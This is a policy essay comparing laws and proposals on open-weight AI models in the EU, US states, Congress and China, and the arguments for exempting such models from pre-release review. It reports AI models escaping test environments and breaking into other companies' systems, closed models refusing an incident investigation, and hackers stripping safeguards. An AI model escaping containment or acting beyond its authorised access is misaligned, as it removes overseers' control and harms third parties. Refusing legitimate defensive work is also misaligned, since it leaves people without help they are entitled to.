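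A model belongs in the upper tier if its abilities match those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that they do once training compute exceeds 10^25 operations. The provider then has two weeks to notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, and can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, for example because it does well on benchmarks or has many users.

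Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model is well above the EU threshold, though it was below the American one. DeepSeek-V3, the model from which DeepSeek made R1, is probably below both. It uses 37 billion parameters for each token (a word or piece of a word), and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. At the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, training took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the EU threshold. R1 was one of the strongest open-weight models of early 2025. For efficient open models like R1, the Commission's power to designate may matter more than the compute threshold.

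The Act exempts open-source models from the duties to write technical documentation and inform companies that build on them, since anyone can already inspect such a model. For a model to qualify, its developer has to publish the weights, the architecture and information on how to use it, under a free licence. Under Commission guidelines from July 2025, a licence doesn't count if it forbids commercial use or restricts companies with very many users. Llama's licence requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for permission, so Llama models of any size probably don't qualify. The exemption doesn't apply to models with systemic risk, because being able to inspect a model doesn't make it less useful to an attacker.

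The duties in the upper tier are broad, so outside experts wrote a Code of Practice to fill in the details. The Commission published it in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, and companies that sign can use the Code to show they comply with the Act. Signatories always have to assess four risks: CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over the model and harmful manipulation. For CBRN and cyber, they have to consider whether the model significantly lowers the barriers for attackers or significantly increases the damage they could do, which is close to asking about uplift.

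A signatory first defines risk tiers by capability and decides which tiers it would accept. It then tests the model, in many cases with independent evaluators, and reports the results to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. If the risk is unacceptable, the signatory must reduce it before going ahead. The signatory sets its own limits and makes the first decision, but the AI Office can challenge both.

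The Code makes some duties depend on how the developer releases the model, though it doesn't forbid open weights. Safeguards must hold up against attacks such as fine-tuning, taking into account how the developer plans to release the model. This standard is hard to meet for a downloadable model with dangerous abilities, because anyone can fine-tune it for as long as they like. The Code suggests withholding the weights at first as one possible precaution. Developers must protect weights from theft until they publish them, unless the model is less capable than one anyone can already download. The US export rule of January 2025 contained much the same exception.

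Changes that other people make to an open model are harder to regulate. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model becomes its legal provider only if the modification uses more than about a third of the original training compute. Removing safeguards takes far less compute, so the duties stay with the original developer, who has no control over the modified copy.

The duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not fine providers until August 2, 2026. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also demand documents, test models and order a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Models already on the market before August 2025, including Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek R1, have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission probably has most of its influence over open weights before publication, when the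 developer still has to explain its plans, because a recall order wouldn't remove copies that people already have.

The Code's influence varies between companies. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Mistral, a French company that publishes many of its weights, signed it. Meta refused, and the first group of signatories included no Chinese developer. Companies that don't sign still have to obey the Act, but must find their own way to show that they do.

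Despite these limits, the EU has the widest scheme in force. *Toward a Federal Framework*, in which the Washington think tank CSIS compares laws, bills and company commitments, finds that the EU scheme covers more models, risks and kinds of harm than any US state law.

### SB 1047 and the shutdown problem

California's legislature passed a much stricter bill, SB 1047, in August 2024. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer had to have a way to shut it down completely. The bill also banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties from a CBRN weapon or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

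Critics said the shutdown duty was unworkable for open weights because no developer can switch off copies on other people's computers. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the bill, amended it so that the duty applied only to copies under the developer's control. The amendment addressed the objection as stated, but opponents still often cited the "kill switch" as a reason to reject the bill. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, warned in *Fortune* that August that programmers would hesitate to build on models that might be taken away.

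The bill's rule on modified models was probably a bigger obstacle to open weights. It required developers to take reasonable care that modified versions of their models didn't pose unreasonable risks either. A modified version counted as someone else's new model only after fine-tuning that used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. If someone removed the safeguards with less fine-tuning than that, the original developer would still have been responsible for the modified version, even if it had never seen it. Supporters could reply that the rule was meant to do this, because only the developer can prevent the harm, by not publishing the weights.

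Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that it picked out models by size and cost and could miss smaller ones that were just as dangerous. CSIS found the bill's shutdown duty in none of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York. It also concludes that modest bills close to what companies already do have become law, while stricter ones have failed.

### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

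SB 53, which Newsom signed a year after the veto, has the same compute threshold of 10^26 operations. Most of its duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They have to publish and follow a framework explaining how they test for and reduce catastrophic risks, and summarise their risk assessments when they release a new model. Smaller developers above the compute threshold only have to publish basic information and report serious incidents.

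SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition covers incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. It is less clear whether it covers a model helping a human hacker, even though much of the concern about cyber risk is about that kind of help.

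SB 53 gives officials no power to stop a release. A developer could find a serious biological risk, describe it honestly and publish the weights anyway, unless its own framework promised to withhold the weights of such a model. Breaking that promise would violate the law. The state can seek up to $1 million per violation, which gives companies a reason not to promise too much in their frameworks.

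The law has no exemption for open models. Its definition of deployment includes offering a model for others to copy or modify, so publishing weights triggers the same reports as selling access. The security duty applies only to unreleased weights. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A company that has published its weights may have to learn about an incident from the news, without the logs it could check if it hosted the model.

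New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a ban on releasing models that create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes that removed the ban and brought the act close to California's SB 53. An earlier version had also required outside evaluations, but legislators dropped that requirement after fierce opposition, according to CSIS. The act still differs from SB 53 in some ways. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, it allows 72 hours for incident reports, sets fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations, and requires large developers to file ownership information with the state.

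Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to hire independent auditors, while California's law leaves outside audits optional. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists SB 315, like the California and New York laws, as enacted. An audit shows the state whether a company is following its framework. Audits are particularly useful for open-weight models if they happen before release, because afterwards the company can correct its procedures but can't undo the release. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Trust but Verify* that how California implements its law will affect AI governance well beyond the state.

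### The 2024 Senate framework

In April 2024, Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King published a framework for tiered review of AI models, limited to biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear risks. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations that were either general-purpose or meant for bioengineering, chemical engineering, cybersecurity or nuclear work. The framework would have required developers to tell the government when they started training such a model, build in safeguards against the four risks and get a federal licence before releasing it. The senators suggested several bodies that could do the review, including the Commerce Department, the Energy Department and a new agency.

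Their framework dealt with open weights more directly than any of the later American proposals. Its licence tiers would have determined how widely a developer could share a model. A low-risk model could get a licence for open release, while a riskier one might get a licence only for vetted customers or limited public use. The government would therefore have decided whether a model could be released openly, a choice that SB 53 and RAISE leave to the developer.

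At the end of 2024 the same group of senators turned the framework into a bill, S. 5616, in the U.S. Congress. It would have created an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office to oversee frontier models, advanced chips and rented computing power. The bill lapsed within weeks, when that Congress ended and Romney retired.

### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, took a different approach in July 2026 when they introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives. It grew out of a longer discussion draft from June and resembles the state laws more than the Senate framework. The July text has three tiers of developer:

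- A developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations has to publish transparency reports and report incidents.
- With more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, it also has to publish a safety framework and hire an auditor every year.
- Above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, it also needs a licensed independent verification organisation, a private body that assesses whether its precautions are adequate.

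Only about five companies would be in the top tier. In *What They're Saying*, a collection of mostly favourable comments released by Rep. Lori Trahan's office, Samuel Hammond praised the bill for concentrating on the few companies at the frontier and leaving "the rest of the ecosystem alone". This focus is a reasonable way to protect start-ups from paperwork. But the tiers depend on money as well as compute, and a company that gives its models away may earn little from them, so a start-up could publish the weights of a very capable model without having to hire a verification organisation.

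The July text has no general exemption for open weights and no ban on them. Its definition of deployment, like California's, includes making a model available for others to modify or copy. The text also lists releasing weights as an example of a "substantial modification", a change that requires a new assessment of catastrophic risk. A company that had sold access to a model and then decided to publish the weights could not simply reuse its original assessment. This is sensible because the original may have relied on filters and account bans that the company would be giving up.

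Verification organisations would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. For an open-weight model, that would presumably mean weighing the benefits to privacy and research against the loss of control. The bill covers help with CBRN weapons and, unlike California's definition, help with cyber weapons.

It is less clear about the baseline for marginal risk. A model's help with a weapon counts towards catastrophic risk only if it "is not publicly available". A developer could argue that anything an existing open-weight model can do is publicly available, so a new model that only matches it adds no catastrophic risk. But a separate clause excludes information only if people can find it somewhere other than in a foundation model, which suggests that existing models shouldn't count as public sources. Regulators or courts would have to settle this, and their answer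 would determine how much each open release weakens the case against releasing the next.

The bill would also let regulators raise the compute and money thresholds but not lower them, according to a summary from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026). Raising them makes sense if ordinary models come to exceed 10^26 operations without being dangerous. But regulators could not lower them if better algorithms or distillation put dangerous abilities into models well below the compute threshold, as many open-weight models are.

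In an emergency, the Commerce Secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use. A first order could last 45 days and a final order could last 90, and each would need a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk. The power would cover every frontier developer, including those outside the top tier. Like the EU's recall power, it would matter for open weights mainly before publication.

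LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the July bill as pending in committee. On November 19, Trahan released a summary of a revised version in an announcement carried by Targeted News Service. Obernolte has not formally joined it. The July text would have overridden parts of the California, New York and Illinois laws, including their rules on incident reports, but the revision would leave stronger state laws in place. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the revision would give the government power to block dangerous models but would set no binding federal safety standards.

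### MONITOR and SAFE

The other two proposals go further. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3. His release on Targeted News Service said it would bring needed oversight to the most advanced and most dangerous AI development. The bill would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Independent verification organisations would evaluate the models, and a new regulator in the Commerce Department would decide whether to approve them. Hashim and colleagues describe this as putting the Trump administration's current practice into law.

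Representatives Sara Jacobs (D), Celeste Maloy (R) and Don Beyer (D) published an outline of the SAFE AI Act in November, followed by a discussion draft. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before even internal use. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that looked unacceptably dangerous. CAISI could limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities. The announcement from Jacobs's office, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), also lists incident reporting and civil penalties, and describes the bill as "a floor – not a ceiling" for state laws.

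Neither that announcement nor Hashim and colleagues' comparison of the three proposals mentions a separate rule for open weights. If the final texts have none, an open-weight model would go through the same review as a closed one. Early testing would be especially valuable for an open-weight model, because government evaluators who saw it during internal use would have time to find problems before the developer released the weights, which can't be undone.

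The liability rule in the SAFE draft could matter even more to open-weight developers. It would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. If the rule also applied to downloaded copies, a company that published weights would be liable for systems it could not monitor or switch off, perhaps after a stranger had modified them. Some developers would probably stop publishing their most capable models, which could be good or bad depending on how dangerous those models are.

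Most of SAFE would take effect only after 18 months, though the emergency power would start almost immediately. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind closed ones in cyber, an ability that a closed model first showed on the day the bill passed could be downloaded 11 to 14 months before most of the duties began. The White House is pushing some of the same checks without a law. Its "SI Force" has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors, according to Hashim and colleagues.

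None of these bills sorts models into detailed levels of danger, but *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a policy proposal from November, would. Federal science, defence, intelligence and health agencies would agree on hazard levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, with required safeguards at each level. The proposal borrows from the Energy Department's categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle pathogens. Both systems rely on containment. If a high AI hazard level also required containment, it would in effect ban open weights for models at that level.

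Any bill that Congress hasn't passed lapses when the new Congress begins in January 2027. The sponsors will have to reintroduce their proposals, and the new versions may treat open weights differently.

### Chinese guidance

Chinese companies make most of the leading open-weight models, and American bills can't directly control what those companies publish. China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services for the public in China, so they don't cover a company that publishes weights without offering such a service. Many providers that are covered must pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before launch. The official tests mainly cover banned political content, discrimination, violations of people's rights and similar problems.

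The Chinese government's guidance on catastrophic misuse is in the voluntary AI Safety Governance Framework, which the country's national cybersecurity standards committee published in September 2024 and revised a year later. The committee warned that terrorists could use AI to learn about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles, and recommended leaving sensitive material on these subjects out of training data. This precaution suits open weights better than a filter does, because a filter is easy to switch off, while restoring missing knowledge requires finding the material and training the model on it.

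The 2025 revision also covers open-source models. It warns that flaws in a popular base model can spread to everything developers build on it, and that criminals can use open models to make malicious ones. It proposes grading AI risks by how capable a system is and by where and how widely people use it. But it sets no level of biological or cyber ability above which a developer should keep the weights private.

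The Chinese government also promotes open source. Its Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 called for more international cooperation on open-source AI. A strict limit on publishing weights would conflict with that policy and with the strategy of several of the country's best-known AI companies. Developers therefore seem to decide mostly for themselves whether to hold back a dangerous model, as Z.AI did when it kept the weights of GLM-5.3 private until it had finished its safety evaluations.

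## The case for leaving open-weight models out of review

The best-known defence of open weights is a three-page industry letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). It came out on July 24 with 25 signatories, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Palantir and the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, promoted it in his first post on X, but Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) credits Microsoft with coordinating it. Google and OpenAI signed that weekend, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). By August 3, the web version, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), listed more than 270 signatories, including Amazon and SpaceX. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* reported that Anthropic was the only frontier developer that declined to sign.

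The letter never mentions China, but the threat of a ban on Chinese models helps to explain its content. Four days before the letter, news came out that the Trump administration was reviving a plan for such a ban, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* (2026). That same week, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions against Chinese open-model developers over alleged theft of American technology.

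### What the signatories ask for

They want the government to give start-ups and researchers more access to computing power, invest in shared datasets and evaluation tools, and avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. They also defend distillation as a normal technique and want narrow laws against unlawful copying instead of broad limits. They admit that developers lose control of weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace, but they say prohibiting open weights is the wrong response.

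A government can test models without prohibiting open weights, and the signatories take no position on whether it should test them before release. They discuss cyberattacks but not biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. They also do not say what a developer should do if its own tests show that a model could help a novice make a dangerous pathogen.

They do support "rigorous benchmarking and evaluation", along with protections against "real and demonstrated harms". If a bad result in a pre-release test counts as demonstrated harm, this is close to what supporters of mandatory testing want. If the harm has to happen first, the protections would come after thousands of people had copied the weights. The vague wording probably made it easier for companies that disagree about testing to sign the same letter.

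The letter, then, argues against a ban and provides only part of the case for exempting open models from review. The White House exempted them from its August framework without explaining why. *Model Panic*, from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, comes closer to defending an exemption. It recommends voluntary federal guidelines and argues that restricting particular models does little to contain their capabilities.

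### Who gains from open weights

Most of the signatories have a commercial reason to support open weights.

| Group | Examples | Likely gain |
|---|---|---|
| Chip and server makers | Nvidia, Dell | Organisations that run their own models need hardware |
| Cloud companies | Microsoft, Amazon | Customers rent computers to run models that someone else paid to train |
| Developers that publish weights | Meta, Mistral, Reflection | They can keep publishing |
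| Software companies | ServiceNow, Replit | Cheaper models to build products on |
| Mostly closed developers | Google, OpenAI | Less obvious, though both publish some smaller models |

Nvidia has a particular interest in open models because the smaller clouds and companies that host them mostly don't design their own AI chips, as Tom's Hardware points out, and have to buy them. Google and Amazon design their own. The Decoder's *Microsoft's open-weight AI push is so obviously an Azure play it hurts* ties that push to Microsoft's cloud business.

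Closed developers have the opposite interest. Before OpenAI and Google signed, The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* argued that they would gain most from a crackdown. This applies to Anthropic too, although its chief executive, Dario Amodei, says the company has never advocated a ban. Some supporters of open weights have less to gain commercially. The Open Forum for AI, a group of universities and nonprofits led by Carnegie Mellon University, wants more American open models because they lower costs and give users local control, according to Open Source Initiative's *We Must Open the Frontier* (2026).

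### Cost and competition

Only one company, or a few approved ones, can sell a closed model. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) explains that any company with enough servers can offer an open-weight model, so hosts compete and push the price down towards the cost of computing. According to R Street Institute, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 scores within one percentage point of the leading American models at roughly a fifth of the price.

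Even opponents of Chinese AI accept that customers benefit. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's China committee spent seven months investigating why American companies use Chinese open-weight models, and found that the models were cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best models. They also found that the low prices may not last, because the leading Chinese developers are making heavy losses with state support, and some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms.

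These are good reasons not to ban open weights, but much weaker reasons not to test them. A 30-day review would delay the savings from a model by a month, and only a refusal to allow publication would eliminate them, for that model alone. Most customers would still have plenty of models to choose from, because tasks such as sorting support tickets don't require a model that can break into a hardened network.

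### Outside inspection

The signatories compare open weights with open-source software, whose code anyone can read and improve. Linux, for example, runs more than 96% of the world's million busiest web servers, according to the R Street Institute. Open weights similarly let researchers study a model's inner workings and test new safeguards without asking the developer. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) credits open-weight models with enabling breakthrough research, but recommends tiered release.

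Publishing a fix works less well for open-weight models than for open-source software. If a researcher reports a flaw in Linux, its maintainers publish a fix, and users install it because they want to be safe. If a researcher finds that an open-weight model gives dangerous help with weapons, the developer can publish a safer version, but the people who want that help will keep the old one. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, makes the related point that community review generally makes ordinary software more secure, whereas users of open-weight models can remove the safeguards with minimal effort.

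Weights are also much harder to read than code. Nobody can tell what a model can do by looking through billions of numbers, so researchers mostly find out by testing it. The value of outside inspection is therefore a better argument for testing models than for exempting them from review. If researchers do some of the testing before the weights are published, their findings can still affect the decision to publish. Developers can give outsiders the weights under contract, or stage access, as Z.AI did with GLM-5.3.

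### Defenders and private data

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face first tried to investigate with Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable, but they refused much of the work because their safeguards didn't distinguish between analysing an attack and launching one. It then used a compressed version of GLM-5.2, which helped it work out how the intrusion had happened. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) uses the case to argue that the safeguards on closed models can harm security.

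This is probably the best example for the open-weights side. Closed developers can offer vetted defenders a version with fewer refusals, as Anthropic did with Mythos, but a company that has just been hacked may not have time to apply. It can download an open-weight model immediately and run it itself, without sending evidence of the break-in to another company.

Attackers get the same advantages. R Street Institute reports that hackers on Russian-language forums discussed how to strip the safety controls from GLM-5.2, the model that helped Hugging Face. Security experts told CyberScoop that low-level criminals, who used to lack the skill or money for serious attacks, would be among those who benefit most from widely available AI tools. Whether defenders or attackers gain more is an empirical question, and the answer for software may not hold for biology, where defences take much longer to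 deploy.

If defenders do gain more, that is a reason to publish a model like GLM-5.2 but not to skip the test, since Hugging Face could have used the model in the same way if reviewers had tested and approved it. The example does show that refusing to approve a model can weaken security as well as cost money, and reviewers would need to take this into account.

Keeping private data on one's own computers and running models locally raise fewer difficulties. Brookings gives the example of a rescue drone, which can't wait tens of milliseconds for a distant server. Models that fit on a drone or in a car are usually far smaller than those that would reach the top tier of a review, so a well-designed scheme would rarely affect them.

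### Abilities that spread anyway

R Street Institute's main argument is that if skilled people can assemble a dangerous ability from parts that are already public, holding back one model mostly inconveniences people who follow the rules. Within weeks of Anthropic's decision to limit Mythos Preview to selected organisations, two security firms, Vidoc and Aisle, got comparable results on the same software by running several older open-weight models together. The Japanese developer Sakana AI later reported that Fugu, which also coordinates several models, matched both Mythos and Fable.

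Unlike the arguments about cost or private data, this one counts against review itself, because reviewers who test models one at a time could miss what the models can do together. But the security firms may have had an easier task than Anthropic, because they already knew which software contained serious flaws. They were also experts, so their success is weak evidence of what novices could do with the same models, and novices are the people a single, easy-to-use model would help most.

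Another problem with using this argument to defend the August exemption is that, if abilities spread anyway, reviewing closed models is pointless too. R Street Institute could accept that conclusion because it opposes restrictions on both open and closed models, but the White House can't, because it reviews closed models and exempts open ones.

### Independence from a few hosts

Many governments want AI that another country can't switch off. Demand for this "AI sovereignty" has gone from a niche concern to a widely shared priority, according to Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*. Open weights are one of the cheapest ways to get it, because a country can adapt an existing model instead of paying to train its own. Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* counts 50 government-backed language-model projects outside the United States and China. Of the 40 that disclose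 how they build their models, 23 (58%) rely on open weights at least in part. Of those 23, 19 start only from an open-weight model and 4 also build models from scratch. The remaining 17 only build from scratch.

The June shutdown of Fable and Mythos made this concern more concrete. Critics quoted by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warned that the shutdown might undercut the American government's efforts to sell AI abroad.

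Switching to Chinese open models doesn't fully solve the problem. In July, China's Commerce Ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models, possibly by barring public release, according to a Reuters report cited in *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* (2026) by CNAS, a Washington think tank. In October, China proposed new export controls, which CNAS called a potential shift away from the country's long support for open weights. The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) concluded that Beijing was keeping the supply open while making clear that it could cut it off. A country can keep using a model it has already downloaded, but it depends on the developer for the next one. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) adds that Chinese companies give away the weights to sell the products and services around them.

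A review before release is compatible with this kind of independence, because once the weights are public, the reviewing government has no more power over foreign users' copies than anyone else. Foreign governments might still object if the US government alone decided which models the world could download. They could reasonably ask for a role in the testing without opposing testing itself.

### Small developers

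Large closed developers have lawyers, secure facilities and regular contact with officials, and small open ones mostly don't. If a review cost $2 million in staff time and secure computers, that would be 0.2% of a $1 billion training budget but 10% of a $20 million one. Delay is also harder on a start-up that is running out of money, and Hedlin notes that some open-weight developers already struggle to raise capital because investors doubt that free models can make money.

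Rules designed around closed developers can also require what open developers cannot do, as the original shutdown duty in SB 1047 did. Brookings warns that if a few closed developers come to dominate American AI, they could capture regulators and get rules that keep out competitors. The private briefings on the August framework make this fear easier to understand.

But this argument is about small developers, and an exemption for open weights is a poor way to help them. It covers Meta and Nvidia, which can easily afford a review, but not a start-up that sells access to a closed model. A better-targeted rule would exempt models with modest abilities, whether open or closed. Amodei says recent industry proposals would do this for models from start-ups and universities.

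The hard case is a small developer with a very capable model, perhaps one built cheaply by distillation. The company's small size doesn't make the model safer. The government could still require review but remove most of the burden on the developer by running the tests at its own expense and promising an answer within a fixed time.

### Competition with China

Hedlin argues that if the United States gave up on open weights, Chinese models would replace American ones in other countries, and some might be more dangerous. American developers could instead use their lead in safety research to build open models whose safeguards are harder to remove, and spread those methods with each release. He also thinks that American proposals for joint safety rules would be more credible in Beijing if the United States had frontier open models of its own that the rules would cover.

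American open models are behind China's. Tom's Hardware reported that in 2026 the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis scored Nvidia's largest open model, Nemotron 3 Ultra, at 47.7 on its intelligence index and China's Kimi K2.6 at 53.9. But the American models fell behind while their developers were free to publish whatever they liked. The causes seem to be mostly commercial. Hedlin describes a shortage of capital, and the Manhattan Institute blames American companies for releasing open models irregularly, which makes it hard for other developers to plan around them. Exempting open models from review wouldn't fix either problem.

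The remedies these authors propose depend on testing. Hedlin wants the government to promise tens of billions of dollars to American developers whose open models meet set standards for performance and safety. The Manhattan Institute would protect leading developers from antitrust liability when they cooperate on security, if they commit to regularly publishing capable open-weight models. Each model would first have to pass an independent risk evaluation.

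China may review its own open models too. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, expect it to allow free release of basic models, require a security review for frontier ones and keep the most sensitive ones inside the country. But Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that Xi Jinping called for both openness and control in the same July speech, and thinks the government has yet to decide how to balance them.

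An American review would put American developers at little disadvantage if China also reviews its frontier models, and a 30-day test would delay them by only a month if it doesn't. Refusing to allow a release would hurt them much more if a Chinese company then published an equally capable model. The danger would be public anyway, and the American developer would have lost its customers without making anyone safer. This is a serious argument against refusing release when an equivalent model is already available, or soon will be. But someone has to test both models to know whether their dangerous abilities are equivalent.

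## The case for one test, with release depending on the result

Many critics of the August exemption also oppose a ban on open weights. They want every sufficiently capable model to go through the same tests before release, whether or not its developer plans to publish the weights, and they would hold back only the models that turn out to be too dangerous.

### Amodei's position

Dario Amodei gave the best-known version of this view in a post that Anthropic published on July 27, 2026, three days after the industry letter that the company declined to sign. He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and opposed the ban on Chinese models that American officials were reportedly considering. He mainly fears that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful models and use them to gain military superiority or repress its own people. Such a government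 could train its most dangerous model in secret and give it only to its army, so rules about published weights wouldn't help. To address this, he wants tighter controls on chips and action against large-scale distillation.

He also worries about cyber and biological attacks, and about models that behave in ways their developers didn't intend. He thinks open weights may well carry more of these risks than closed models, because developers can't easily monitor them or take them back. But banning American companies from using Chinese models wouldn't reduce these risks, since attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

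Amodei proposes mandatory testing for cyber, biological and alignment risks before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed. Less capable models would be exempt. He writes that whether open models are riskier, and whether developers can reduce the risk, "should emerge from testing, rather than be decided in advance". He doesn't say how capable a model must be to need testing, so legislators would still have to decide whether to set the threshold by training compute, tested ability or comparison with other models.

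Amodei disputes the industry letter's claims that open weights make it easier to develop safeguards and that broad access helps defenders more than attackers. He thinks the opposite is at least as likely. In biology, a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while defending against it would take years even with an effort like Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that accelerated COVID-19 vaccines.

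Tests before release can settle only part of this disagreement. They can measure how much a model helps someone attack a network or work with a pathogen, but not how many defenders will adopt the model or how fast hospitals and software companies will act on what they learn. Reviewers would have to estimate those things, so two careful reviewers could disagree about whether to allow publication given the same test results.

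Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reported that the White House AI adviser David Sacks and others accused Anthropic of using safety concerns to defend its closed-model business. Amodei agreed that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition, but said this had never been his goal. A testing rule could also help Anthropic, because the developer of a closed model that fails can add filters or restrict who uses it and then try again, while an open-weight developer has to change the model itself or keep the weights private. But this difference comes from the nature of open release, and people with no models to sell have reached much the same conclusion as Amodei.

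### MacCarthy's argument against the exemption

In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) agrees with the industry that banning open models is a terrible idea, but thinks the industry's campaign went too far in winning them an exemption. MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, treats publishing the weights as a business decision that still leaves a company with a duty to reduce the foreseeable risks of its product.

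His best example is Meta's Muse Spark. Version 1.1 is a closed model. During cybersecurity testing, it reached the internet because of a configuration error by the testing company, Irregular, and then altered another company's systems. Meta disclosed this on August 5, almost four weeks after it had made the model available to the public. Meta plans to publish the weights of version 1.2. Under the exemption, that plan would remove version 1.2 from the government's review, even though Meta could no longer switch it off if it did the same thing.

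MacCarthy adds that the open-weight model Kimi K3 also escaped its test environment, though it did not break into anyone else's systems. These cases of misbehavior provide little evidence about whether a model would help a novice build a weapon. But they show that open and closed models can fail in the same way, which is enough for his argument that reasons to review one also apply to the other.

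He also thinks a review has no force unless a model that fails it is kept off the market. Sexton (2026) takes the same position in *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the Washington think tank Third Way, and finds a gap in the FRONTIER Act. The bill provides for audits and emergency orders, but it doesn't require anyone to decide before a model's release whether to block it.

Sexton wants decisions to be temporary and reversible wherever possible. With open weights, only a refusal to release can be reversed. Reviewers who turn a model down can approve it a month later, when they have better tests or defenders have repaired the software that the model could attack. This is a good reason to refuse in doubtful cases, at least when the possible harm is very large and the delay is short.

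### The same test with different pass marks

*Beyond the Binary*, the tiered-release proposal from the Centre for Future Generations (July 2025; preprint February 2026), recommends openness in proportion to demonstrated safety and says developers have no common standard for demonstrating it. In May 2025 Anthropic put extra protections on its closed model Opus 4 because it might help with CBRN weapons. That same month DeepSeek updated its downloadable R1 model, which then scored higher than Opus 4 on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks don't measure help with weapons, so R1 may have been less dangerous than Opus 4, but outsiders had no good way to find out without a shared test.

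Under the proposal, government testing institutes would set risk thresholds for specific threats, with help from specialists in areas such as chemical weapons. Developers would then need evidence that a release is below the thresholds. Most models could stay fully open. If a model is above a threshold but useful to science, the developer could let approved researchers download it, much as UK Biobank gives approved scientists access to medical data. The developer could also let them use the model in a sandbox, a controlled environment where they never receive the weights. A model too dangerous for any of these arrangements "must not be released at all".

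Sandboxes are safer than approved downloads, because one careless or dishonest recipient can make the weights public. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week copies were circulating online. An approved download of a dangerous model would need much stricter security.

Open-weight and closed models can take the same test but have different pass marks. Suppose 100 people ask a closed model for help with an attack, and the host's filters and account bans stop all but five. If the developer publishes the model's weights, the filters and bans no longer apply, and all 100 might get help. Tse and colleagues therefore recommend treating an open-weight model as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one.

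They sort models into green, yellow and red zones. A developer can publish a green model's weights in full, but only if the risk would stay acceptable even after someone deliberately removed the safeguards. The developer can offer a yellow model in stages or to vetted users, and suspends the release of a red one. The boundaries also depend on how well society can defend itself. A model that is too dangerous to publish this year might be acceptable later if software companies have fixed the flaws it can exploit or DNA suppliers have started screening orders.

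### DeepSeek's tiers

On December 3, 2026, DeepSeek posted a 12-page summary of such a policy on its website. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reported that others had described the policy as China's first frontier risk policy designed specifically for open-weight release. DeepSeek promised to keep publishing weights, but no longer for every model regardless of risk.

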